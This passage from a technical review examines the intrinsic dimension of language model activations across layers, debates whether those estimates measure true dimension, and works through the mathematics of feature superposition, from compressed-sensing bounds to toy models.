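| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The TwoNN peaks all lie between 19 and 22, even though the longest vectors have more than two and a half times as many entries as the shortest. The paper concludes that the peak is remarkably consistent across sizes. But within each family the larger model has the higher peak, by about 1 with TwoNN and by 3 to 4 with maximum likelihood. Cheng and colleagues also found that the peak rises with size in Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, though it rises much more from the first to the second than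 from the second to the third. So the dimension seems to grow with model size, but far more slowly than the length of the vectors. With 1,800 points, the estimates may also be too low to show all of the growth.

Other recent figures fall in a similar range. Joshi and colleagues mostly found dimensions between 5 and 37 on multiple-choice and arithmetic tasks, in models with vectors of 768 to 4,096 numbers. Viswanathan and colleagues found about 10 for single prompts. Some of the spread may come from the inputs rather than the models, since questions that all follow one template vary less than a sample of Wikipedia.

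### What happens at the peak

Cheng and colleagues argue that the peak marks the stage at which a model has first built a representation of the grammar and meaning of its input. Their main evidence comes from probes, small classifiers that they trained to predict a given property of a sentence from a layer's activation vectors. If a probe succeeds, the layer contains information about that property.

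Two of the probes tested for superficial properties of a sentence (its length and which of a thousand given words it contains). Their accuracy fell sharply around the start of the peak. Three others had to detect sentences in which two neighbouring words had been swapped, a noun or verb had been replaced with a random one, or two clauses were in the wrong order. Their accuracy reached or approached its maximum within the peak and then mostly stayed at that level. In OPT, whose peak comes later, their accuracy also took longer to level off. Classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments followed the same pattern.

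A second line of evidence uses the points' neighbours. Take two layers A and B and find each text's nearest neighbour in A. Then rank all the other texts by their distance from it in B, and note the rank of that neighbour. For N texts, the information imbalance is

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A).

If the neighbours are the same in both layers, Δ is close to 0. If A contains no information about which texts are close together in B, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. With 10,000 texts, an average rank of 500 gives a Δ of 0.1. Cheng and colleagues say that A contains most of the information in B when Δ is below 0.1.

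Δ from the peak layers to the first layer was high, so texts that are close together at the peak are often far apart in the input. Δ can also be measured between two models, and it was low where their peaks coincided. The models thus arrange the same texts similarly at their peaks, even though they had different developers and at least partly different training data.

Models whose peak started earlier also predicted the next word better. The rank correlation between the start of the peak and the model's average next-word surprisal (lower is better) was 0.65 (p = 0.01). For the height of the peak it was −0.46 (p = 0.09), which is weak evidence that higher peaks go with better prediction. Both correlations use 15 points, one for each combination of five models and three text collections. The three points from each model are hardly independent, so even the first result is less certain than its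 p-value implies.

Valeriani and colleagues had found meaning later in the network. In their protein and image models, the layers where intrinsic dimension dips after its peak best grouped images by category and proteins by distant evolutionary relationship. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the methods may explain part of the disagreement. They trained probes on the last token, while Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all tokens and checked whether nearest neighbours belonged to the same group. A trained probe can detect a property that affects the distances between points too little for a nearest-neighbour test to find. Both findings could therefore be right if the information is available at the peak but becomes the main influence on distances only later.

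### Grammar and multiple-choice questions

In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) first confirmed the peak in the middle layers of six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including three that the earlier study had not covered. They then compared pairs of sentence types that differ in complexity but share most or all of their other properties.

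Baroni and colleagues compared sentences made of four short clauses joined by "and" with sentences whose clauses were joined by "that". "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" puts two statements side by side, whereas with "that" the second becomes part of the first. In each model, they computed the dimension for five samples of 10,000 sentences of each type. The two types had similar dimensions in the first layers. Around the peak or just before it (considerably earlier in Qwen 2.5), the dimension of the "that" sentences became higher, and it stayed higher up to the last layers. The difference was mostly smaller with three clauses, and slight or absent with two. Sentences with "or" also had a lower dimension than those with "that", so the effect is not specific to "and".

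The second comparison was between "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" and "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting". The second sentence is harder for people because a clause separates "potters" from its verb. It also had the higher dimension, but only up to the peak. After that the curves merged, and in four of the six models the first sentence then had the higher dimension. Baroni and colleagues measured the dimension at the last token, and they point out that only the first sentence ends inside a nested clause. Sentences with two possible readings had a slightly higher dimension than unambiguous ones across most layers.

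These differences are more informative than the absolute values, which largely increased with text length. The dimension was highest for 100-word passages, lower for the 18-word sentences with four clauses, and lower still for the shorter sentences.

Baroni and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the same next word. Removing a layer generally disturbed the "that" sentences more than the "and" sentences. In four of the six models, agreement dropped clearly for layers within the peak. This shows that those layers matter for nested sentences, but not that their high dimension matters, because removing a layer removes everything it computes. The other two comparisons showed no such difference.

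Joshi and colleagues tested where in a model the correct answer emerges by converting each layer's vector directly into scores for the next token, as if the model ended there, and checking whether the correct answer scored highest. On school and university science questions, accuracy always rose most sharply after the peak in dimension. On questions about cause and effect, the peak was sharper, and accuracy rose as the dimension fell. The dimension peaked clearly in what the MLP blocks add to the residual stream, but changed more smoothly in the stream itself. Cheng and colleagues had measured the stream, so the peaks in the two studies are not directly comparable.

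Joshi and colleagues also found that putting more solved examples before the question in the prompt lowered the dimension of the last MLP block's output. In arithmetic tests with up to 50 examples, accuracy generally rose as the dimension fell, although some smaller models got worse after a certain number of examples. The researchers stress that these are correlations, and that the peak coming before the confident answer only weakly suggests a cause.

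## Do the estimates show the true dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer (AISTATS 2026) accept the measured estimates for each layer as data, but argue that they do not show the true dimension of the activations. They show that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, yet the estimates rise in the early layers of nearly every network. If they are right, the estimates are unreliable even for comparing layers.

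### Why the true dimension cannot rise

A function is Lipschitz if, for some fixed number L, inputs a distance s apart always give outputs at most L × s apart. Linear and convolutional layers have this property, and so do the usual activation functions, pooling, normalization and the addition of a block's output to the residual stream. A step with L = 3 followed by one with L = 2 stretches distances at most sixfold, so a network built from such steps is also Lipschitz.

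The proof uses the pointwise dimension from earlier, the limit of log P(r) / log r, where P(r) is the share of the data within distance r of a point x. Suppose a layer sends x to y. Every point within r of x lands within Lr of y, so the share of outputs within Lr of y, written Q(Lr), is at least P(r). Taking logarithms and dividing by log(Lr), which is negative for small r and so reverses the inequality, gives

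log Q(Lr) / log(Lr) ≤ log P(r) / (log r + log L).

As r shrinks, log r goes to minus infinity and the constant log L becomes negligible. The left side then tends to the dimension at y and the right side to the dimension at x, so the dimension at y can't be larger than the dimension at x. A layer can flatten a sheet into a line, but not the reverse. A space-filling curve does turn a line into a square, but it has to stretch some tiny distances by arbitrarily large factors. The same result holds for the Hausdorff dimension, another standard definition, which depends on how efficiently small sets can cover a shape.

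One exception that Schulte and Rügamer mention is standard attention, which is Lipschitz only on bounded inputs. This matters little in the language models that Cheng and colleagues studied, because a normalization step before each attention block keeps the block's inputs bounded. Another is top-k gating, which switches parts of a network on and off and so makes the output jump. But a gate has finitely many settings, so if the network is Lipschitz within each of them, the Hausdorff dimension still cannot rise.

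### Separate surfaces and finite texts

Photographs may lie on several disconnected surfaces, perhaps one for each category. Pointwise dimension is local, so the proof applies to each surface separately. The Hausdorff dimension of a finite union is that of its highest-dimensional member. For example, a sheet and a separate curve together have dimension 2, and no Lipschitz layer can raise that. Schulte and Rügamer also estimated the dimension for single ImageNet categories in ResNet-34, and the estimates still rose, so mixing categories is not the cause of the rise.

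They prove a stronger result for language models. By the strict definition, the activations of every language model have dimension zero at every layer. A vocabulary is finite, so the possible texts of finite length are countable, which means they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A layer can therefore produce only countably many different vectors, and a countable set has dimension zero. In the formula, if a vector has probability c, then P(r) around it never falls below c, so log P(r) stays bounded while log r falls without limit, and their ratio goes to zero. Schulte and Rügamer don't extend this to images, because light varies continuously and pixel values only approximate it.

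The result is correct, but it mainly shows that researchers are not trying to measure dimension in the strict sense. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² texts of 20 tokens, so researchers cannot tell from a sample of 10,000 that the full set is discrete. Calling a sheet of paper two-dimensional is still informative, even though the sheet is a finite set of atoms.

### What the estimators respond to

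Schulte and Rügamer also examined the neighbour distances used to compute the estimates, using 10,000 Wikipedia passages and three language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B). Neighbours moved farther apart from one layer to the next. In the early layers, the distances to the 1st and 2nd neighbours grew by about as much as the distances to the 32nd and 64th, which pushed the ratios towards 1. For example, neighbours at distances 10 and 10.5 have a ratio of 1.05, which corresponds to a TwoNN dimension of 20.5. Adding 10 to both distances lowers the ratio to 1.025 and raises the dimension to 40.5. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell.

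The number of entries per vector is the same at every layer, and the average angle between vectors hardly changed, so neither could explain the pattern. The vectors did get longer, and their lengths closely tracked the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that a model moves the last-token vectors of different texts apart as it adds context to them.

However, longer vectors alone can't explain the estimates, because doubling every vector doubles every distance and leaves the ratios unchanged. In the convolutional image networks, the estimates rose and fell even though the vectors tended to get shorter from layer to layer. The ratios approach 1 when near and far distances grow by similar amounts. Variation in new directions has roughly this effect, because if each point moves independently in many of them, every squared distance grows by about the same amount. So the growing distances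 may be a sign of additional directions of variation rather than an alternative explanation for the estimates.

Schulte and Rügamer found that another quantity has a very similar profile. Divide each variance λᵢ from principal component analysis by the total variance to get a share pᵢ. The von Neumann entropy is

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

The entropy is zero if all the variance lies in one direction, and log n if n directions share it equally. For variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 0.87. Raising e to that power gives an effective number of directions of 2.4, close to the participation ratio of 2. In language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks, the entropy rose and fell much as the dimension estimates did. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are better understood as reflecting how evenly variance is spread over straight directions.

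The estimator must also respond to structure that the variances don't capture, because Ansuini and colleagues' artificial points had the same variances as the last hidden layer of VGG-16, and therefore the same entropy, but a far higher TwoNN estimate. A study by Lee and colleagues (2025), as summarized in Karasan's *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026), supports this. During training, nonlinear estimates tracked how language models combine the meanings of words, while linear measures captured more superficial properties of the text.

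### Dimension at a finite scale

The proof concerns the limit as distances shrink to zero, but estimators work at the distances between sampled points. For example, if 1,000 points are scattered over a strip one metre long and a tenth of a millimetre wide, neighbouring points are typically much farther apart than the strip is wide, so a nearest-neighbour method gives a dimension of about 1. If a layer then stretches the width by a factor of 10,000, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The strict dimension is 2 both before and after, so the theorem holds. But the higher estimate also reflects a real change, because differences across the width that were negligible before the layer are large after it.

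This suggests a different quantity, the slope of log P(r) against log r at a chosen distance r. It is meaningful for finite sets of points, and Lipschitz layers can raise it. Schulte and Rügamer propose that, at a minimum, a reliable estimator's values must never rise from one layer to the next. A method that correctly detected that the strip had widened would fail this requirement.

For language models, the argument also has a gap, because the theorem limits the dimension of whole texts, with all their token vectors, but does not rule out a rise in the dimension of the last-token vectors alone. For example, 10,000 texts of equal length that all end in "bank" have identical last-token vectors before the first layer, but different ones after the first attention block has brought in context. No function of the last-token vector alone could make identical vectors differ, but a layer acts on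 the vectors of all tokens together. The theorem does apply in full to Ansuini and colleagues' measurements, which used complete layers of image networks.

A dimension measured at a finite scale depends on that scale, and Osman and colleagues worked out how in one important case. They cut Wikipedia passages off at a chosen word in the fourth sentence and applied GRIDE to the Qwen3-8B vectors for those words, with 10,000 passages per sample. The dimension was higher for nouns than for prepositions when the samples contained over 2,600 different nouns but only about 43 different prepositions. When both samples contained 25 different words with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

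The reversal happens because the vectors of one word cluster together even when the contexts differ. Suppose N passages end in n different words, each equally often, so that each word has m = N/n passages. Osman and colleagues write k for the farther of the two neighbours that GRIDE uses and k/2 for the nearer. Any point has at most m − 1 companions with the same word. As long as k is smaller than m, both neighbours can belong to the word's own cluster, and the estimate describes how one word's vector varies with context. Once k reaches m, the farther neighbour must be a different word. Once k/2 reaches m, both must be, and the estimate describes how words differ from one another. The transition therefore begins at m = k, which means at

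n = N/k

different words.

Osman and colleagues used k = 128 for this comparison. With 10,000 passages, that puts the transition at 78 words, so the 43 prepositions are below it and the 2,600 nouns are far above it. Allowing for differences in word frequency, the original comparison mostly measured variation within individual words for prepositions and variation between words for nouns. The matched comparison measured variation within words for both.

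Osman and colleagues tested the formula on samples with between 1 and 10,000 different nouns, at six values of k from 16 to 512. When they plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves for all six values coincided and rose through the predicted point, with no fitted parameters. The transition occurred in the same place in seven other models and with the maximum likelihood estimator. The assumption about clusters held almost perfectly in the early and middle layers. In the last layers of Qwen3-8B, only 20 to 40 percent of the neighbours were the same word in the most varied samples, still far above chance.

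The middle-layer peak appeared on both sides of the transition, so it does not depend on which kind of variation the estimate captures. Samples at the transition also had a second, sharper peak in the late layers, which Osman and colleagues consider an artefact. The late peak that Cheng and colleagues found could partly have the same cause, because their estimates mix the two kinds of variation. In 10,000 passages of ordinary text, a last word such as "the" recurs hundreds of times, while many others appear once.

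### Is there a smooth surface at all?

In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the vectors that a model looks up for its tokens, before any layer has processed them, lie on a manifold, a smooth surface without sharp bends. For each token, they counted how many others lay within a distance r and plotted the logarithm of the count against log r. On a manifold, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the dimension, so a significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold.

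| Model | Tokens | Tokens failing the manifold test | Median dimension, smaller radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand failed, but a single irregular point is enough to rule out a manifold. Passing the test is not evidence of smoothness. Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser model, the fiber bundle, which allows extra directions of small extent, like the thickness of a sheet. Under this model, the slope may fall with distance but not rise. In every language model except Pythia, a few tokens failed this test too. The test is valid only below a certain distance, which the researchers had to estimate by inspecting plots, so a failure can also mean that the surface bends sharply.

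The median estimated dimension of the same GPT-2 vectors is 389 at the smaller radius and 14 at the larger. The larger figures can't be taken literally, because 50,000 points are far too few to measure hundreds of dimensions, and Llemma's 4,096 is just the length of its vectors. The estimates also vary greatly between tokens. At the smaller radius, a quarter of GPT-2's tokens have a dimension of 20 or less and a quarter have 531 or more, so a single figure for the whole cloud averages over very different neighbourhoods.

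*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* accepts this result for the starting vectors but proposes that the vectors in later layers lie on a smooth manifold. Any finite set of points lies on some smooth surface if the surface can bend sharply enough, so the proposal rules nothing out unless it limits curvature. Robinson and colleagues prove that, for almost all transformers, irregularities in the token vectors carry over into the output if the response is long enough. They estimate that 97 tokens would be enough for Mistral. They also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens give less stable answers, but leave testing this to future work.

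### What remains without the word "dimension"

Most of what Cheng and colleagues found at the peak would hold even if their estimate didn't measure dimension. They used the estimate to choose a range of layers, then examined those layers with probes and comparisons of neighbours, which don't assume that the estimate is a dimension. The estimate peaks only in trained models reading coherent text, and probes for grammar and meaning first do well at the peak layers. These layers also had less in common with the layers after them than other layers did. Pythia and OPT, the two models with the highest estimates, contained more information about the other models' neighbours than the other models contained about theirs.

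A layer's estimated dimension also corresponds strongly to how well its activations predict people's brain responses to language, as Cheng and Antonello (2024) found in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*. They give initial evidence that this correspondence comes mainly from the models building up meaning from parts, not from predicting the next word.

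The explanations are less certain than the findings. Cheng and colleagues suggest that high dimensionality lets a layer hold rich linguistic representations. But if the entropy peaks at the same layers, evenly spread variance would explain the probe results just as well. Cheng and colleagues propose a causal test that restricts the dimension of different layers while a model processes language.

Claims about the actual number of dimensions are weaker still, because two calibrations of the same estimator can give estimates that differ by 100 dimensions or more. Huang and colleagues found this in image networks. They cite Schulte and Rügamer's argument and draw conclusions only from the shape of the profiles and how sensitive the profiles are to calibration.

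### Rewriting a network without changing what it does

A measurement of a model should give the same result for two versions that compute the same function. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match produces such a version. In August 2026, Karasan used this kind of rotation to test parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many principal components to keep. The method shuffles each vector entry separately across tokens, which destroys the correlations between entries. It then keeps the leading components whose variance is larger than the shuffled data would produce.

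The result depends on the choice of axes. If all the variance lies in a single entry, shuffling that entry doesn't change the variance, and the method keeps no components. If the same cloud is rotated so that the variance spreads over several entries, shuffling breaks up the correlation between them. The method then keeps one component, as long as the sample is large enough.

Karasan applied five rotations to each of five small language models and checked that their outputs stayed the same. The test used passages from three question-and-answer datasets. In the median comparison, the component count changed for 79 percent of passages. The median change was only 2 components out of about 39, but the changes altered 26 percent of the decisions that used these counts to judge whether a passage contained the evidence for an answer. In a version of the test where the variances of the principal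 components were identical before and after rotation, 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed. Repeating the original analysis with a new random shuffle and no rotation changed only 74 of 1,200 counts and none of the decisions.

The measures discussed so far pass this test. Rotation preserves every distance and every principal variance, so it cannot affect TwoNN, GRIDE, the participation ratio or the entropy. But some networks can be rewritten in other ways. VGG-16 uses units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. If we multiply such a unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000, the network still computes the same function. The strict dimension also stays the same, because both the stretching and its reversal are Lipschitz. But the cloud becomes 1,000 times longer along one axis, so points can have different nearest neighbours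 and the estimate can change. For a network like this, a finite-scale dimension therefore depends partly on the scale that training gave each unit. The axes of a language model's residual stream cannot be rescaled individually in this way, because stretching one would change the result of the normalization steps.

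## How could a layer hold more features than it has dimensions?

A space with 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If a layer of that width stores 131,072 features as directions, some of them must overlap, so measuring one feature also picks up traces of others. Superposition works only if this interference stays small. The amount of interference depends mainly on how many features are active at once.

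### Three features in a plane

Take three directions in a plane, each of length 1 and 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation vector is w₁ and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, the correct strengths of all three features, even though the activation vector has only two entries.

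If the first two features are both active, the activation vector is w₁ + w₂ and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU sets the −1 to 0, which leaves the right two features at half their strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), the same as when none is active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions to represent red, green and blue. A dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue then has the same vector as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. The packing works if the colors are sparse. If a color can contain at most two of the three components, salmon is impossible and every vector stands for exactly one color.

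With that limit, one could also recover the correct strengths when two features are active. The reading of −1 means that the third feature is absent, leaving two unknown strengths and two numbers from which to solve for them. A ReLU applied to each reading separately can't do this, so the number of features a layer can hold depends on how one reads them.

### Room in high dimensions

Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about ±1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016. Suppose 64 features with random directions are active at strength 1. Each shifts the reading of any other feature by about 1/64, up or down at random, so the shifts mostly cancel. Their total grows only with the square root of the number of active features, so the noise is about √64/64 = 0.125.

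The readout therefore averages 0 for an inactive feature and 1 for an active one, with a standard deviation of 0.125. A threshold of 0.5 is four standard deviations from both averages. An inactive feature's readout exceeds it about once in 30,000 times, so a dictionary of 131,072 features would produce about four false positives per activation vector. With 16 active features, the standard deviation halves and false positives almost never occur.

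The number of directions that fit is enormous. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 implies that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a short proof with explicit numbers. They fill each direction with random entries of +1/√d or −1/√d. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is then at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). Among m directions there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair does so is below

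m² exp(−dμ²/2).

Whenever this is less than 1, a suitable set of m directions exists. In 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees about 28,000 directions with all overlaps below 0.1. Allowing overlaps of up to 0.2 raises the number to about 6 × 10¹⁷.

Choosing the directions carefully instead of at random can't reduce their typical overlap much. The Welch bound, a classical result, implies that the root-mean-square overlap of 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions is at least 0.0154, compared with 0.0156 for random directions.

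### How many dimensions do k active features need?

Small overlaps between pairs of directions do not guarantee that a readout can recover the active features. The three directions in the plane are as far apart as possible, but the readout still fails when all three features are active. We need to know which sums of directions a readout can separate into individual features. We write d for the number of dimensions, m for the number of features, and k for the largest number of features that can be active together.

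Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics concerned with recovering sparse signals from few measurements, had an answer by 2006. With suitable directions, a number of dimensions of order

k log(m/k)

is enough to recover every combination of up to k active features exactly. The readout considers all the sets of strengths that could have produced the activation vector and selects the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. The formula is close to a count of information: as Shi and colleagues note, it takes about k log₂(m/k) bits to specify which k of m features are active. For 64 active features out of 131,072, k log(m/k) is 488. The theorem leaves a constant factor open, so this only indicates the scale.

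A network can't carry out such a search in one step, because a neuron only applies a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Garg and colleagues therefore split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is the familiar one that the activation vector h is a sum of fixed directions, weighted by the features' strengths fᵢ. The second is linear accessibility, which means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with h gives the feature's strength to within a tolerance ε:

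|bᵢ · h − fᵢ| < ε.

Garg and colleagues prove that recovering features with a linear readout requires many more dimensions than recovering them with nonlinear methods such as classical compressed sensing, though researchers have often treated the two conditions as equivalent. If the linear readout must work for every combination of up to k of the m features, with strengths between −1 and 1, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions needed with a linear readout, compared with roughly doubling them in classical compressed sensing.

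The square comes from the worst case, in which k active features all push a reading in the same direction. To keep their total below ε, each overlap must be below ε/k. Putting μ = ε/k into the formula for random directions gives

d = 4k² log m / ε².

For 131,072 features with 64 active and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives about 772,000 dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, it guarantees correct readings only when at most four features are active.

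The lower bound rules out any large improvement from a cleverer design. The proof uses the table of dot products between every probe vector and every feature direction. A perfect readout needs ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but vectors with only d entries can't come close to such a table if d is too small. Garg and colleagues apply this to every large enough group of features, then use a counting argument to show that at least 2k features must disturb the same probe. At least k of them disturb it in the same direction, so an input with exactly k of those features active makes the reading too inaccurate. Adding an offset and a ReLU to the probe does not change how the required number of dimensions grows. The proof needs k to be small compared with m. For 131,072 features and a tolerance of 0.5, it covers up to 18 active features. It gives no exact minimum for d because its constant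 is unspecified.

A feature's probe vector can point a different way from its direction. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a cat probe perpendicular to the happy direction still reads "cat" perfectly. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which all feature directions are nearly parallel and every feature is still readable, but their constructions require long vectors. If all direction and probe vectors have length close to 1 and the tolerance is small, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature's direction, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

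### Typical inputs are easier than the worst case

A text that activates exactly the k most troublesome features for some probe may never occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks for less. For any one set of k active features, randomly chosen directions should give correct readings with high probability. Without noise from other sources, it is enough to have

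d = (2k/ε²) log(2m/δ),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. This grows with k instead of k². For 64 active features out of 131,072, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure chance of 1 percent, the formula gives about 8,700 dimensions instead of 772,000. In 4,096 dimensions it allows 29 active features instead of four.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for features that are either on or off and are read with a ReLU and an offset. If features turn on independently at random and their directions are spread out evenly enough, the readout can identify the active features as long as there are far fewer than d/log m of them. If the readout must work for every combination of active features, the number active can be at most of order √d, even with the best possible arrangement of directions.

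In Ivanitskiy and colleagues' example with 50 directions in 25 dimensions, the overlap between any two directions is exactly 1/7 or −1/7. With three active features, an inactive feature's reading is at most 3/7 and an active one's is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a threshold between the two always separates them. With four, both readings can be 4/7 in the worst case, so no threshold works for every input. Yet they also show an input with six active features that the readout identifies correctly, because the overlaps happen to cancel.

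The independence assumption is doubtful for text. A passage about Christmas is likely to mention December, so the features for Christmas and December are often active together. This could make interference worse than in the random model, or it could help. Vompa cites work by Prieto and colleagues in which features that occur together have similar directions, so each strengthens the reading of the other.

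### Toy models

These results concern arrangements that people or chance have chosen. In their 2022 paper on toy models, Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements. They trained very small networks on artificial data, so they knew every feature in advance. Each feature xᵢ was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list of features x into a shorter vector h and then rebuilt it:

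h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with each direction, and b contains one trainable offset per feature. Training minimized the average over inputs of

I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + …,

where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers gave to feature i.

In one experiment, the network had to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all features were always active, it stored the five most important in one dimension each and dropped the other 15. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones. Without the ReLU, the same network never stored more than five features, no matter how sparse they were.

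When a single feature is active, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so that interference adds no error. A slightly negative offset also removes small positive interference, although it weakens the true signal a little. Without a ReLU, all interference counts as error, and that error always outweighs the benefit of storing an extra feature.

The change from separate to shared dimensions can be sudden. Shi and colleagues analyze a simple case with two features and one dimension, where each feature is on independently with probability p. A network can store one feature and drop the other, with an expected squared error of p. It can also store them in opposite directions, as +1 and −1. A ReLU readout then fails only when both features are on and cancel out, so the total expected squared error is 2p². For p = 0.01, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002. The errors are equal at p = 0.5, and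 storing the features in opposite directions gives the lower error when p is smaller.

In this example, the ReLU readout explains about 99 percent of each feature's variance at p = 0.01. The best linear readout explains 50 percent, no matter how rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore perform poorly on a feature that the network has stored almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of jump in trained networks with two features and one dimension, and confirmed it by calculating the loss of each arrangement. They call the jump a phase change, and where it occurs depends on the relative importance of the two features as well as their sparsity.

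In larger toy models, the features formed regular shapes. The researchers trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / [(Ŵᵢ · W₁)² + (Ŵᵢ · W₂)² + …].

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, |Wᵢ| is its length, and Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each feature in the triangle from the start of this section has D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The measured fractions clustered at 1/2 and 2/3, and at the values for tetrahedra (3/4), pentagons (2/5) and square antiprisms (3/8), which are cubes with one face twisted. The shapes tended to lie at right angles to one another, so features in one did not interfere with features in another.

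The shapes distort when features differ in frequency. Five equally frequent features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon. When one feature became more frequent, the others moved away from it. When that feature became rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the fifth feature.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are at least partly peculiar to their model, and other toy models support this. Shi and colleagues report that a model by Scherlis and colleagues, which uses a different loss, tends to form one large block of shared dimensions rather than many small shapes. They also report that correlated features can form clusters and rings.

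### Proofs that superposition is the best arrangement

Training could stop at a suboptimal arrangement, so mathematicians have looked for the best possible loss directly. In the model by Scherlis and colleagues, whether features share dimensions in the best arrangement depends on their kurtosis. A feature's kurtosis is its average fourth power divided by the square of its average square. If it is above 3, the value for a bell curve, features of intermediate importance can share dimensions. Below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. For a feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p and otherwise 0, the kurtosis is 1/p, so sharing can lower the loss when the feature is active less than a third of the time.

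Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved how large the gain can be in a model close to that of Elhage and colleagues. They replaced the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, which also suppresses interference, since a reading of 1 stays at 1 while 0.1 falls to 0.001. They measured how much a network can reduce the loss compared with always outputting zeros. If all stored features have perpendicular directions, the best reduction is proportional to p × d, where p is the chance that a feature is active. With overlapping directions and the cube, it is proportional to p × d³, provided there are more than d³ features and p is at most about 1/d³.

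With 10 dimensions, superposition can reduce the loss about 100 times as much as perpendicular storage does, ignoring constant factors. When features are this sparse, the upper and lower bounds agree, so no arrangement can do substantially better. For more common features, superposition still beats perpendicular storage when p is small, but the bounds are far apart and the exact gain is unknown. Superposition doesn't help a linear network, however sparse the features are.

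### Computing is harder than storing

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored, such as whether a text is both in French and about a dog. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit on such tasks. The network receives on-or-off features and must output, for each pair in a given list, whether both features are on. If only a few of the answers can be "yes" at once, storing m answers takes on the order of log m dimensions, but computing them takes far more.

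This is because the network's weights must specify which answer goes where. There are m × (m − 1) × … × 1 possible orders for m answers, so specifying one takes about m log m bits. A network with a fixed number of layers, d × d weights in each and a fixed number of bits per weight can hold only about d² bits, so it can compute at most on the order of d²/log d answers. For d = 4,096, that is about two million, up to a constant factor, whereas the number of features the same layer can store grows exponentially with d. Adler and Shavit also designed networks that come close to this limit when at most two inputs are on.

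The limit applies to a network design that must be able to handle every such list of pairs. A network built for a single fixed task can be smaller. In 2024, Hänni and colleagues designed a layer that checks, for every possible pair of features at once, whether both are on. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and an offset of −1, so it becomes active only if at least two of its inputs are on. The average over the neurons that receive both features in a pair indicates whether both are on. Other active features sometimes trigger these neurons too, but this is rare when few features are on.

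The number of neurons grows roughly with the square root of the number of features if the features are in superposition in the input, and only with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features if each feature has its own input. Even the slower growth is impractical at realistic sizes, since a million features would give about 25 billion neurons before any constant factor.

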